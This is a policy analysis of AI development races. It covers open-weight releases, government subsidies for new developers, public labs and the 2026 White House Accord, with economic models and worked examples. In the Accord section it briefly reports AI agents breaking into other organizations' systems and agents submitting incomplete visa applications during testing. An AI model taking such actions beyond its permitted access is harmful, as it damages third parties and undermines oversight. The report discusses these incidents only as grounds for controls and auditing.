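An open-weight release gives outsiders a model that someone else paid to train. Suppose it lets the entrant in the running example cut its lag from 12 months to 4. Its chance of winning rises from 11.9% to 19.8%, and entry is worth $19.8 billion, nearly twice what it costs. But everyone can use the free model, so customers will pay less for one that is only slightly better. If free models also halve the prize, entry is worth $9.9 billion, which is less than it costs, and the entrant stays out.

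The result depends on how much of the lag a release removes and how much of the prize it destroys:

| Entrant's lag after the release | Chance of winning | Fall in the prize that makes entry unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 19.8% | About 50% |
| 7 months | 16.5% | About 39% |
| 10 months | 13.6% | About 26% |
| 12 months (no help) | 11.9% | About 16% |

A release may also reduce the entry cost. With a 4-month lag and half the prize, a saving of about $100 million would be enough to make the entrant enter again. The release also helps other outsiders. If the prize stayed at $100 billion, five developers could start 4 months behind and each still expect a profit, while only two could do so if they started 12 months behind.

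Today's release provides the starting point, but the prize depends more on what developers release later. Suppose the winner would earn its $100 billion evenly over two years, but only until a free model matched its own. A match after one year would halve the prize. A match after four months would leave less than $17 billion, and even a developer level with the three incumbents would stay out. So far, free models have reduced earnings much less than this. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when the best open models were only months behind.

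### What the weights leave out

Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) notes that an organization with a model's weights still needs computing power and expertise to run and modify the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and answering questions would take additional memory.

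Developers that release a model's weights usually withhold their training data, training code and records of failed experiments. A newcomer can train the released model further, or use it to write software and generate new training data. But to build a larger model or one with a different design, the newcomer normally has to train from scratch, which requires much of what the developer withheld.

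A newcomer that downloads a model four months behind the frontier falls further behind while it builds its own training system, because the incumbents keep working. If building that system takes four months, the newcomer's lag is eight months and its chance of winning is 15.5%.

The parts that open-weight releases leave out may be getting harder to replace. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that frontier progress now comes from combining many small and medium improvements, which takes expensive infrastructure. Developers of early language models could copy one another by collecting text from the public web, but training now increasingly concerns fields such as law and health care, where much of the useful data is not public. Interconnects expected closed models to pull far ahead in some of these fields during 2026.

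### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, meaning that a closed model had first performed as well about four months earlier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

Other evidence from that summer suggests a small gap. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), cites a Mozilla report that found the average gap had narrowed sharply but unevenly over the past year. The investor Tunguz (2026) observed in July that open models had never taken a clear lead.

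An average lag can hide large differences between tasks. A model trained to do well on public tests may appear closer to the frontier than customers find it to be. The lag also compares models rather than companies, so it is a poor guide to how long a company starting from those models would need to reach the frontier.

### Who builds on released models

An open-weight release has almost no downside for companies that sell services built on open weights. They no longer have to pay a supplier or risk being cut off by one, and they were never competing for the prize that the release shrinks.

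Most of the evidence of heavy use concerns these companies. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that by August 2026 people had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. According to Mozilla's report, 79% of developers build with open models. Few organizations can afford frontier development, so almost all of this work must be adaptation.

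Estimates of open models' share of use vary widely. Krikorian puts it at about a third of the world's AI work. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, found that open models handled 69.1% of the classified traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, as Tunguz acknowledges, so their choices don't represent the whole market.

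Chinese developers supply many of these models. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* states that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. But Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, an opinion article by members of the same venture capital firm, attributes the figure to an estimate by their colleague Martin Casado. a16z's study with OpenRouter found that Chinese open models reached 30% of use in some weeks of 2025.

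Krikorian reports that open models account for about a third of use but about 4% of revenue. If both figures cover the same market, open models bring in roughly a twelfth as much revenue as closed models for the same amount of use. This may be partly because companies that run an open model on their own chips don't pay anyone for the model.

Open and closed models differ less in price than in revenue. Tunguz found in July 2026 that, for a typical mix of input and output, the median leading open model was about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. A newcomer that only matches the open models would have to compete with these prices, so it should expect a small *B*, the amount it earns at the frontier if it doesn't win.

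### If every lab published everything at once

Publication could also remove labs' reason to race. Gan considers an ideal case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all labs work from a shared frontier. The labs then slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule.

The argument compares what a lab gains and loses by doing more research. Suppose a lab does enough extra research that it would arrive a month sooner if it were working alone.

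1. When *N* equal labs share their findings, the extra research brings every lab's arrival forward by one *N*th of a month. No lab gets ahead, so each still wins with probability 1/*N*, and the research does nothing to win the prize.
2. The lab still benefits from arriving sooner. With a monthly discount rate of *r*, the gain is *r*/*N*.
3. The extra research raises the cumulative hazard by *V*/*N*, where *V* is the hazard that a month's delay for everyone would remove. All of this increase falls on the frontier that the lab itself uses.
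4. The lab stops speeding up when *V*/*N* = *r*/*N*, or *V* = *r*, which is the condition under a common rule.

When labs keep their findings private, a lab's extra research still adds only *V*/*N* to the hazard, but the lab gains a full month for itself and a better chance at the prize. That is why the racing hurdle is much higher than *r*.

Ideal publication therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, as the common rule does. If the labs kept separate frontiers but awarded the prize by lottery, they would spend 0.33% of their computing power on capability research instead of 0.06%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12%. Sharing findings lowers the probability more than the lottery does because it also stops each lab from gaining a whole month from research that mostly endangers others.

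The condition *V* = *r* does not depend on the number of labs, so under these assumptions a newcomer that joined and published everything would not make the others speed up. The newcomer would also have a 25% chance of winning against three incumbents, so entry would be worthwhile if the prize exceeded $40 billion. Gan holds the prize fixed, but if free findings made it much smaller, fewer developers would want to enter, though the labs' pace would stay the same.

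Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal:

- **Delay.** A lab that publishes late keeps its head start until then. In the running example, a four-month lead over two level rivals raises a lab's chance from 33.3% to 40.3%, which is worth $7 billion.
- **Private research.** Findings that a lab keeps to itself can still put it ahead, so it again has a reason to speed up.
- **Foreign rivals.** Published findings reach other countries, and the model leaves out how developers there would respond. Publishing only within one country would require some way to keep the findings from leaving it.

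An open-weight release also shares less than Gan has in mind, because it publishes a finished model but usually not the findings behind it. Most developers that release their best models are followers, so the race among the leaders continues because no leader has given up its lead. Gan's result is therefore a reason to consider full publication by the leaders, but it only weakly supports the releases that developers actually make.

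### Releases during a slowdown

Suppose the three incumbents delay their arrival by 12 months while an open-weight developer 4 months behind carries on. The developer catches up after 4 months, and if it then publishes its model, anyone with enough chips can start from the incumbents' level. An entrant that did so without losing any time would have at least a 25% chance of winning, or about 38% if it could continue at full speed past the incumbents.

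Any fast follower can threaten an agreement to slow down, but a closed developer that catches up can still join the agreement and stop. An open-weight developer can also stop its own research, but it can't stop others from using or improving a model it has already released.

Open-weight releases matter for safety because, in Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model, capabilities above the safety threshold remain dangerous even during a pause. The firms in their theory control their own technology, but the same reasoning applies to a published AI model, which remains in use whatever its developer later decides. Releasing an AI model that is already below the threshold adds no danger in their theory, though it can still help an entrant.

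However, open developers may not be able to keep up their pace if the leaders slow down. Tunguz raises the possibility that closed models drive the industry forward while open developers copy them. If so, open developers would close the four-month gap within a few months and then slow down too, because they would have nothing left to copy. This is especially likely for developers that depend on distillation.

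A long slowdown is therefore hard to sustain if even one capable open developer stays outside it and can make progress on its own. A short slowdown is much less vulnerable to such a developer. If all three incumbents delayed by six weeks, as Anthropic did, the chance of an entrant 4 months behind would rise only from 19.8% to about 21.5%.

### Why companies give models away

A developer can benefit commercially from releasing the weights of a model that was expensive to build. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats open-weight releases as competitive choices that can reduce a developer's costs or win customers in markets where price matters most.

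One motive for releasing a model's weights is to reduce what rivals earn. A developer that is unlikely to win the prize loses less than the leaders do when the prize shrinks. In the running example, halving the prize reduces expected winnings by about $6 billion for the entrant, if it has already entered, and by $14.7 billion for each incumbent. The entrant gains from making models cheap if doing so would bring it more than $6 billion in extra sales of something else, such as phones or cloud computing.

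Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* argues that a few frontier labs sell models as their main product, while for everyone else in the industry a model is a cost or a way to make another product more valuable. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights and charges companies to run the models on its cloud.

Newcomers can attract attention and customers by releasing a model's weights. Thinking Machines, for example, released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. A company that expects to trail the leaders loses little by revealing its progress.

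An incumbent might also release an older model to discourage entry. Suppose a developer 18 months behind has an 8.0% chance of winning and expects to earn $3 billion even if it loses. Entry is worth $11 billion to the developer, so it enters. If the incumbent releases a model that eliminates the $3 billion but brings the developer two months closer, the developer's chance of winning rises to 9.1% and it stays out. If the model instead brings it six months closer, its chance rises to 11.9% and it enters. An incumbent that wants to keep newcomers out should therefore release a model that is useful to customers but of little help in building the next model.

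Xu and colleagues study a different way openness affects a rival. In their model, an incumbent sets a fee and decides how much technical information to publish. Another company, the deployer, adapts the incumbent's model for its users and can later switch to an entrant's model. Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, but it also makes switching easier, because the deployer can reuse published tools and settings with the entrant's model. Experience with the incumbent's model makes switching harder, because some of it is useless with any other model.

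The incumbent's best choice depends on how much the deployer learns from experience. If the deployer learns little, the incumbent publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the deployer leave later. With more learning, the incumbent restricts openness to keep the deployer. With still more learning, it charges a low fee and can be more open, because the deployer gains enough experience to stay.

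A law requiring full openness could therefore help an entrant win customers and still do harm. An incumbent that can no longer keep the deployer has no reason to charge a low fee initially. Xu and colleagues show that the higher fee can reduce early adaptation so much that the loss outweighs the later benefit of easier switching. The problem can disappear if the deployer's experience is useful with other models.

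Companies also change their policies on releasing weights. Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025 but did not publish the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026. OpenAI added open-weight models in August 2025 but kept its flagship models closed. These choices fit the idea that companies release the weights of models they don't expect to sell at a high price, though two cases can't rule out other explanations, including safety.

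### The 2026 dispute over open models

The dispute escalated in July 2026, when US officials accused Chinese developers of building open models from American ones. According to Idah's *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, Michael Kratsios of the White House alleged that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese firms could face sanctions.

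Technology companies feared that the government would respond by restricting open models in general. On 24 July a group of them published Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argued that open weights strengthen competition and reduce risk, and that the government should address unlawful copying with targeted rules. Truthout counted 25 initial signatories, including Microsoft and Meta, and more than 270 by 3 August. OpenAI also signed, although according to Foundation Capital, OpenAI has reportedly lobbied alongside Anthropic against Chinese open models.

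Two days after the letter appeared, Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, argued in an interview that open models are critical for security, innovation and competition (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Ben Horowitz*). The interview also discussed what would happen if a handful of frontier labs came to dominate AI. Fudenberg and Koh cite Horowitz among the critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents.

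His argument about competition is strongest for services built on models, where free weights clearly make it cheaper to start a company. It is weaker for developing frontier models, because a release can also reduce the profits that would attract a newcomer. His firm, which signed the letter, invests in start-ups and so has a financial interest in cheap models.

The Mint article blames two years of American hostility to open models for discouraging American developers and leaving the field to Chinese ones. One example it gives is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to monitor how others used their models. The article probably puts too much of the blame on American policy, since the bill never became law and Chinese developers had their own reasons to publish. But the bill shows how a safety rule can be hardest on open developers, who can't monitor what users do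 with a model they run on their own computers.

The main argument against open-weight releases is that developers can't recall published weights. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". When a company runs its own model, it can look for abuse and cut off a customer. It can do neither with copies that other people run, and those users can remove the model's safeguards. If testers later discover a dangerous ability, they can warn people, but the copies will still be available.

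Krikorian replies that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei worries about were never customers. He adds that most leading open-weight developers are outside the US government's reach and that two million open models are already on Hugging Face. His argument gives good reason to doubt that restricting American releases would remove abilities that are already widely available. It is weaker for new abilities, because if only closed models can do something dangerous, a criminal has to become a customer or steal a model, and a company has some chance of stopping either.

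He also notes that the loudest safety arguments came as models became cheap enough to threaten the labs' profits. Yet by his own account, Amodei made the same argument three years earlier.

Much of what each side wants is compatible. Truthout observes that the open-weights letter is mainly about spreading customizable models through the economy, while *Pacing the Frontier* is about the most advanced systems. Governments could let developers publish older models whose dangers are well understood while still restricting releases at the frontier. But the best open models are only months behind the frontier, so testers would have little time to learn which models are safe to publish.

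## Subsidies for new developers

A government that wants both a strict safety standard and a new developer can pay part of the developer's costs. In the running example, a standard that costs $3 billion to meet raises the cost of entry to $13 billion, but entry is worth only $11.9 billion. A subsidy of about $1.1 billion covers the difference, so the developer enters. The subsidized developer still has to do the safety work, unlike one that is exempt from the standard.

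The subsidy amount is easy to get wrong. If the standard cost the developer only $1 billion, the developer would enter without a subsidy, so the money would be wasted. If a second developer is also 12 months behind, each has a 10.7% chance of winning, and bringing in both takes a subsidy of about $2.3 billion each.

### Cash, chips, orders and public laboratories

The form of the help matters as well as the amount:

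| Form of help | What it changes | What restores entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Entry cost | $1.1 billion |
| Computing that replaces chips the developer would have bought | Entry cost | A saving of $1.1 billion |
| Additional computing | Speed | Arriving 1.3 months sooner |
| Guaranteed purchases | Earnings at the frontier, even without winning | $1.1 billion in profit |
| A reward for the winner only | Prize | $9 billion |

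When chips are scarce, public computing can both lower an entrant's entry cost and speed up its work. If a government supercomputer spares the entrant a three-month wait, it preserves about $2.2 billion of expected winnings, in addition to what the entrant saves on chips.

Guaranteed purchases don't pay for training up front, although a developer may be able to borrow against a firm order. At a profit margin of 20%, the government would have to order $5.5 billion of services to provide the necessary profit. However, the government pays only if the developer has something to sell, whereas a developer can spend a cash grant and fail.

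A government could also run a developer itself. It would pay the full $13 billion and get back $11.9 billion on average, so its expected loss would be the same $1.1 billion. But it would bear the whole risk of losing the race. It would be able to decide how fast the developer goes, which a grant alone doesn't allow.

### Which developer to subsidize

A subsidy changes how developers behave as well as whether they enter. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer that uses *X*ₚ units for performance and *X*ₛ for safety achieves

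*p* = *b*·*X*ₚᵝ and *s* = *A*·*X*ₛᵅ / *p*ᶿ.

Here *p* is performance and *s* is safety. The productivity of work on performance is *b*, and that of work on safety is *A*. The parameters *β* and *α* measure how much each kind of work gains from more computing, and *θ* measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its system avoids disaster with probability *s*/(1 + *s*). In one version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, and in the other only the winner can.

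The first result concerns the price of computing. At a given level of safety, halving the price leads identical developers to double both *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ, which multiplies *s* by 2 to the power *α* − *θβ*. Cheaper computing therefore improves safety if *θ* is below *α*/*β*, and dearer computing improves it if *θ* is above. If *α* and *β* are both one half, the cutoff is 1. With *θ* at 1.5, doubling both uses lowers an 80% chance of avoiding disaster to 77%. With *θ* at 0.5, it raises the chance to 83%. (These figures leave out any later change in how developers divide their computing.)

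If a government can choose which developer to subsidize, the stronger one is often the better choice. Jensen and colleagues compared two developers, one twice as productive at performance research as the other, and halved the price of computing for one of them. When capable systems are moderately harder to make safe (a moderate *θ*), subsidizing the stronger developer produced more safety, because a bigger lead lets the leader spend more on safety. When *θ* is higher still, giving no subsidy is safest. When *θ* is low and any developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the weaker developer is better, because a developer that falls further behind spends less on safety.

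This counts against subsidizing newcomers, since a developer a year behind is usually the less productive one. In the model, a subsidy can reduce safety even if it goes only to a newcomer that is more careful than the incumbents. Suppose two developers are equally likely to win, only the winner can cause a disaster, and their systems are safe with probabilities of 90% and 70%. The overall chance of safety is 80%. If a subsidy raises the careful developer's chance of winning to 55%, but its rival responds by cutting its own safety to 60%, the overall chance of safety falls to 76.5%. The subsidy would have to raise the careful developer's chance of winning above two thirds to improve overall safety.

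The numbers in that example are invented, but they show how a modest subsidy can backfire. Jensen and colleagues found that helping the more careful developer is reliably better only if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only if the danger comes from the winner alone. When they instead defined carefulness as how much a developer expects to lose in a disaster, it was in many cases better to subsidize the less careful developer, because a lead reduced its incentive to cut corners, while its careful rival cut few anyway. A government that subsidized less careful developers would give developers a reason to appear reckless.

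A subsidy large enough to make rivals practically unable to compete can bring the probability of disaster close to zero, but increasing the subsidy can raise that probability before lowering it. The result holds only if a disaster would also harm the developers and performance is valuable only for winning. Such a large subsidy would also, in effect, create a monopoly and concentrate power. A $1.1 billion grant to one newcomer among three incumbents would be far smaller than the subsidy required.

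These results are weaker than theorems because Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer and accepted each claim if it held at all the parameter values they tested, though the cutoff for the price of computing also follows from the algebra. The model doesn't let developers enter or leave, so it describes how a subsidy changes a race among existing developers. Jensen and colleagues suggest that later research could study contracts that give a developer cheaper computing in return for committing to a level of safety.

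Markets can also produce too little entry. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms may delay entry to learn from a rival's experience first. That is an argument for a subsidy, but the model is about when firms deploy AI, so it is less relevant to whether a government should pay for a new developer's research. Firms in the model also deploy too early when being first is an advantage, and a subsidy could make that worse.

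A government can instead pay for safety research that every developer can use, without adding a competitor. In Gan's baseline, making such research 25% more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old pace. But the labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing, so the risk falls only to 66%. Adding a fourth racing lab, by contrast, raises the risk.

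### A careful public developer

Jensen and colleagues noted that their warnings would not apply to a developer that cared only about safety. A company that needs investors is unlikely to care only about safety, but a public laboratory might. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some environments. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, the argument is that a government project that puts safety before speed would offer a safer route to artificial general intelligence and encourage private firms to be more cautious.

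The example from the discussion of market size can show when this works. Suppose a government adds a public project to the three private firms with six units of resources in total, and fixes the share the project spends on speed. As before, a developer that spends 10% of its resources on speed has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives first. If the project arrives first without causing a catastrophe, each private firm gets half of what it would have earned by winning, perhaps because the government licenses the technology cheaply.

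| Public project | Its share spent on speed | Each private firm's share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25% | 25% |
| 2 units | 10% | 24% | 22% |
| 20 units | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| 20 units, but firms gain nothing from its success | 10% | 26% | 17% |
| 20 units | 40% | 27% | 38% |

Private firms slow down only if they would rather see the public project win than have the race continue, which is the case when the government shares the benefits. If the government keeps everything, they speed up slightly, but the overall risk still falls because the public project is careful and often arrives first. Private firms barely respond to the small project, which arrives first only about 12% of the time, compared with about 62% for the large one.

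The last row shows what happens if the public project starts racing. Its resources make a dangerous outcome more likely, and its haste makes the private firms hurry too. A government unsure whether it could keep the project careful may therefore do better not to start one, because the project that reduces risk most when it is careful can also do the most damage if it races.

Rivals also have to believe that the project will stay careful. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop development for good but suspect that the other never will. In the part of the model that deals with trust, each would prefer to stop if the other did. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Letting outsiders inspect the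 project should help, but at moderate trust, detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can initially make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

A public developer could be a better partner than a company in a joint slowdown. In their later model of pacing, Fudenberg and Koh note that agreements become easier to sustain if firms take into account the losses a disaster would cause the rest of society, and a government has more reason to do this than a shareholder. A government may also be better at guarding the technology. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that without government help, developers may be unable to keep determined states from stealing model weights.

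But governments may not want a careful project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. *Should there be just one western AGI project* notes that a project founded to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead. Its rivals would see it as a developer that never stops. A cautious project therefore needs a purpose that still holds when a competitor makes progress, and probably a budget that doesn't depend on being first.

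### What governments are paying for

More than 60 countries have published AI strategies, but only a handful have backed them with money for their own computing power, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). Most of the money supports wider use of AI or models well behind the frontier.

**India.** The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion). Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* reports that ₹4,563 crore is for computing and ₹1,971 crore is for foundation models. At Anthropic's rate of spending on training, research and internal use, the money for foundation models would last about a week. By August 2026, 237 projects had used the subsidized computing. The program had secured more than 45,000 chips by June, fewer than 200 per project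 if divided equally.

The results include three new models. The largest, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters and supports more than 100 languages. It can run offline, which helps organizations with sensitive data, but it is not a frontier model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about a hundred times as many parameters. The mission's original budget set aside about ₹20 crore, or 0.2%, for safe and trusted AI as a separate activity.

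**United Kingdom.** SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* describes a £1.1 billion government plan for AI sovereignty, meaning national control over important digital resources. The £1.1 billion is more than the break-even subsidy in the example, but the example's entry cost is low by current standards.

The British company Cosine wants to build what its backers call a sovereign frontier model. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, reported that Cosine had signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others, and would train the model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer. techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, which promotes one of Cosine's partners, suggests that government departments look for uses for the model. Britain could thus provide Cosine with computing first and buy from it later. Isambard-AI is large enough to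 train a useful model, but its roughly 5,400 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 are too few for Cosine to compete for the lead, since they amount to around half a percent of even the low estimate for Google DeepMind's stock at the end of 2025.

The Canadian government has authorized up to $1.6 billion for Cohere, as part of a funding round of up to $7 billion, according to Pravda.ru's *Canada invests $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere to secure digital sovereignty*. Pravda.ru is a weak source for Canadian policy, so both figures need confirmation. If they are right, this is the clearest example in this section of government cash for a single developer. The whole round would pay for about seven months of training and research at Anthropic's rate of spending.

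Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an AI model whose larger version has 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. They published its weights, training data and methods. The Harris School says Switzerland is advancing a model similar to the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe. Apertus is public and open, but it is too far behind the leading developers to influence their pace, much like the two-unit project in the example.

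**South Korea.** The science ministry came closer to funding frontier entry in August 2025, when it chose five teams to receive help with computing, data and staff. It asked for models that perform at least 95% as well as the leading foreign ones, which would make a successful team a close follower, and planned to drop teams after regular reviews. Support therefore depends on results, but the main target measures performance and not safety.

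**European Union, Japan and the United States.** In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. These could support frontier training, but developers would share them, and access to one wouldn't cover a developer's research budget for a full year. The AI Act's safety duties apply to a model in the European market whether or not its developer used public money. Since 2024, Japan's GENIAC program has subsidized computing for companies that train foundation models. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot the same year, gives researchers and teachers access to computing, data and models, so it funds wider use.

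Private spending is far larger than any of these programs. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, more than 300 times the British plan. A government that wants a developer that can compete with the established labs would need to spend much more, find a far cheaper method or share the cost with private investors and other governments.

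### National developers against fewer racers

Axios reported that incumbents that fear a race have asked governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. A government that pays for a new developer works against that restraint, even if it agrees about the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may have to choose between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they think other countries aren't adopting similar measures. *Who Can Say No?* compares this choice to the problem of companies that would lose too much by slowing down alone.

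Subsidies become less effective when several governments each support their own developer. In the running example with the $3 billion standard, one government acting alone needs to pay $1.1 billion. If five governments each support a developer that is 12 months behind, each developer's chance falls to 8.1%, and each needs a subsidy of $4.9 billion. Together the governments would pay almost $25 billion, and the race would have eight developers instead of three. Jointly funding one developer would cost much less and add only one developer to the race, but four of the governments would have to accept a laboratory in another country.

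Subsidies also change what incumbents gain from a safety standard. Without a subsidy, the standard can keep a newcomer out, and that benefit can offset what the standard costs the incumbents. If a government pays the newcomer to enter, the incumbents bear the cost and face the newcomer anyway. An incumbent that still supports the standard when it expects such a subsidy gives better evidence that it cares about safety.

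A government could reduce the conflict by requiring the developer it funds to meet the incumbents' safety standard, admit inspectors and slow down when the incumbents do. The incumbents would then face another competitor, but one bound by the agreement. Rivals have agreed to inspections before. *Who Can Say No?* cites the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. The requirement to slow down would be the hardest to enforce, because a government that funded a developer to gain independence may not let foreign companies decide when that developer slows down.

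Many governments can meet their goals without a domestic frontier developer. The World Economic Forum argues that managing the risks of dependence works better than building every layer of the technology at home. A ministry that wants to keep medical records in the country, or to offer services in a language that foreign companies neglect, can adapt an open-weight model on domestic computers. This spending doesn't create another frontier developer, so incumbents worried about safety have little reason to oppose it, although those that sell models may lose customers.

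## Assessing an actual agreement

Five questions, taken in order, can show what a particular agreement does to new developers and to the danger.

| Question | Signs to look for | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | The signatories, the conditions for joining, and qualified applicants that members rejected | A company may be absent because it never applied |
| What changes for outsiders? | New compliance costs, refused access to models or chips, waits for auditors, a slower pace among members | One supplier may refuse a customer for reasons of its own, while several refusals at once are more suspicious |
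| Does entry rise or fall? | Money raised by new labs, researchers leaving to found them, orders for chips | A boom or slump in AI investment affects all of these |
| What happens to the risk? | Serious incidents, outside test results, releases that members delay for safety | Better reporting makes incidents look more frequent |
| Would a narrower agreement do? | Terms that restrict outsiders, or members' business plans, without a clear safety purpose | Some safety reasons have to stay secret |

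It helps to check first whether the agreement changes anything for outsiders, because if it doesn't, a later fall in their funding probably has another cause. If entry does fall, the effect on risk is still uncertain, because formal models give conflicting results on whether having fewer developers is safer.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

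1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

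The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord has no penalties and no limit on the speed of research.

Only the six signatories have made the commitment. Microsoft's and AMD's chief executives attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The quoted text includes no conditions or application procedure for joining, so it creates no formal barrier to membership, but it also gives other developers no right to attend the meetings.

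The Accord currently places no direct burden on a developer that has not signed it. Such a developer breaks no rule by ignoring the Accord, and it gains no time to catch up, because the signatories have not promised to slow down. In the running example, the entrant's chance stays at 11.9% and it still enters.

The agreement could burden newcomers indirectly later. Large customers or insurers might begin to demand an outside audit from every AI supplier. Nvidia also signed, and nearly every newcomer outside China wants its chips. If Nvidia sold only to developers with all four layers in place, the voluntary standard would become a condition of entry. Nothing in the quoted text suggests such a plan, but it would be an important warning sign if Nvidia refused to supply a newcomer on these grounds.

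Since the Accord leaves entry by new developers roughly unchanged, any effect on risk has to come from the signatories' own behavior. Its controls target the right problem, since AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems earlier in the year, but they may be weak in practice. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no common auditor and no single testing method, so a company can choose a lenient auditor.

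AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, argues that every signatory already had all four layers. If so, the Accord changed little. But CNA reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, and to aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. Those dates suggest that at least some of the companies still had work to do, although they may only have needed to formalize existing arrangements.

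The Accord is fairly narrow, since it doesn't restrict outsiders or the signatories' research plans. The meetings are the part most likely to expand in scope. The companies could keep the safety benefit and reduce the danger to competition by limiting the agenda to safety controls, publishing the resulting standards and letting other developers comment on drafts.

### From a voluntary accord toward rules

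Federal officials have begun to build on the Accord. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report. Clayton said on 17 October that the government must make sure the companies' commitments lead to action, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The group is considering mandatory incident reports. Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing.

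The Federal Trade Commission is separately investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the new task force, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Ferguson, one of the most outspoken critics of established companies' efforts to keep out competitors, will therefore help write the task force's recommendations.

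The signatories acknowledged in the Accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." AI Central objects that, if this happened, the six signatories would have written the rules and would already meet them, while open-weight developers and smaller competitors would have to pay to build everything from scratch.

The size of that burden depends on the details. Suppose compliance takes 100 people who each cost $1 million a year, or $300 million over a three-year attempt to reach the frontier. The entrant in the running example would still enter, because entry is worth $1.9 billion more than it costs. The longest lag at which entry is profitable would fall only from 14.6 months to 14.2.

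Waiting for an auditor could matter more than paying for one. With the extra $300 million, a delay of about 2.2 months would keep the entrant out if the incumbents did not face the same delay. They probably would not, because they should have auditors under contract by the end of 2026. Few organizations can evaluate frontier models, and Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside every lab would increase demand for the same people. How long a newcomer waits for its first audit would be one of the best signs of whether a law was deterring entry.

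The board committee could be a different kind of obstacle. A start-up whose founder controls the board may have no independent directors, and some founders would be more reluctant to give up control than money.

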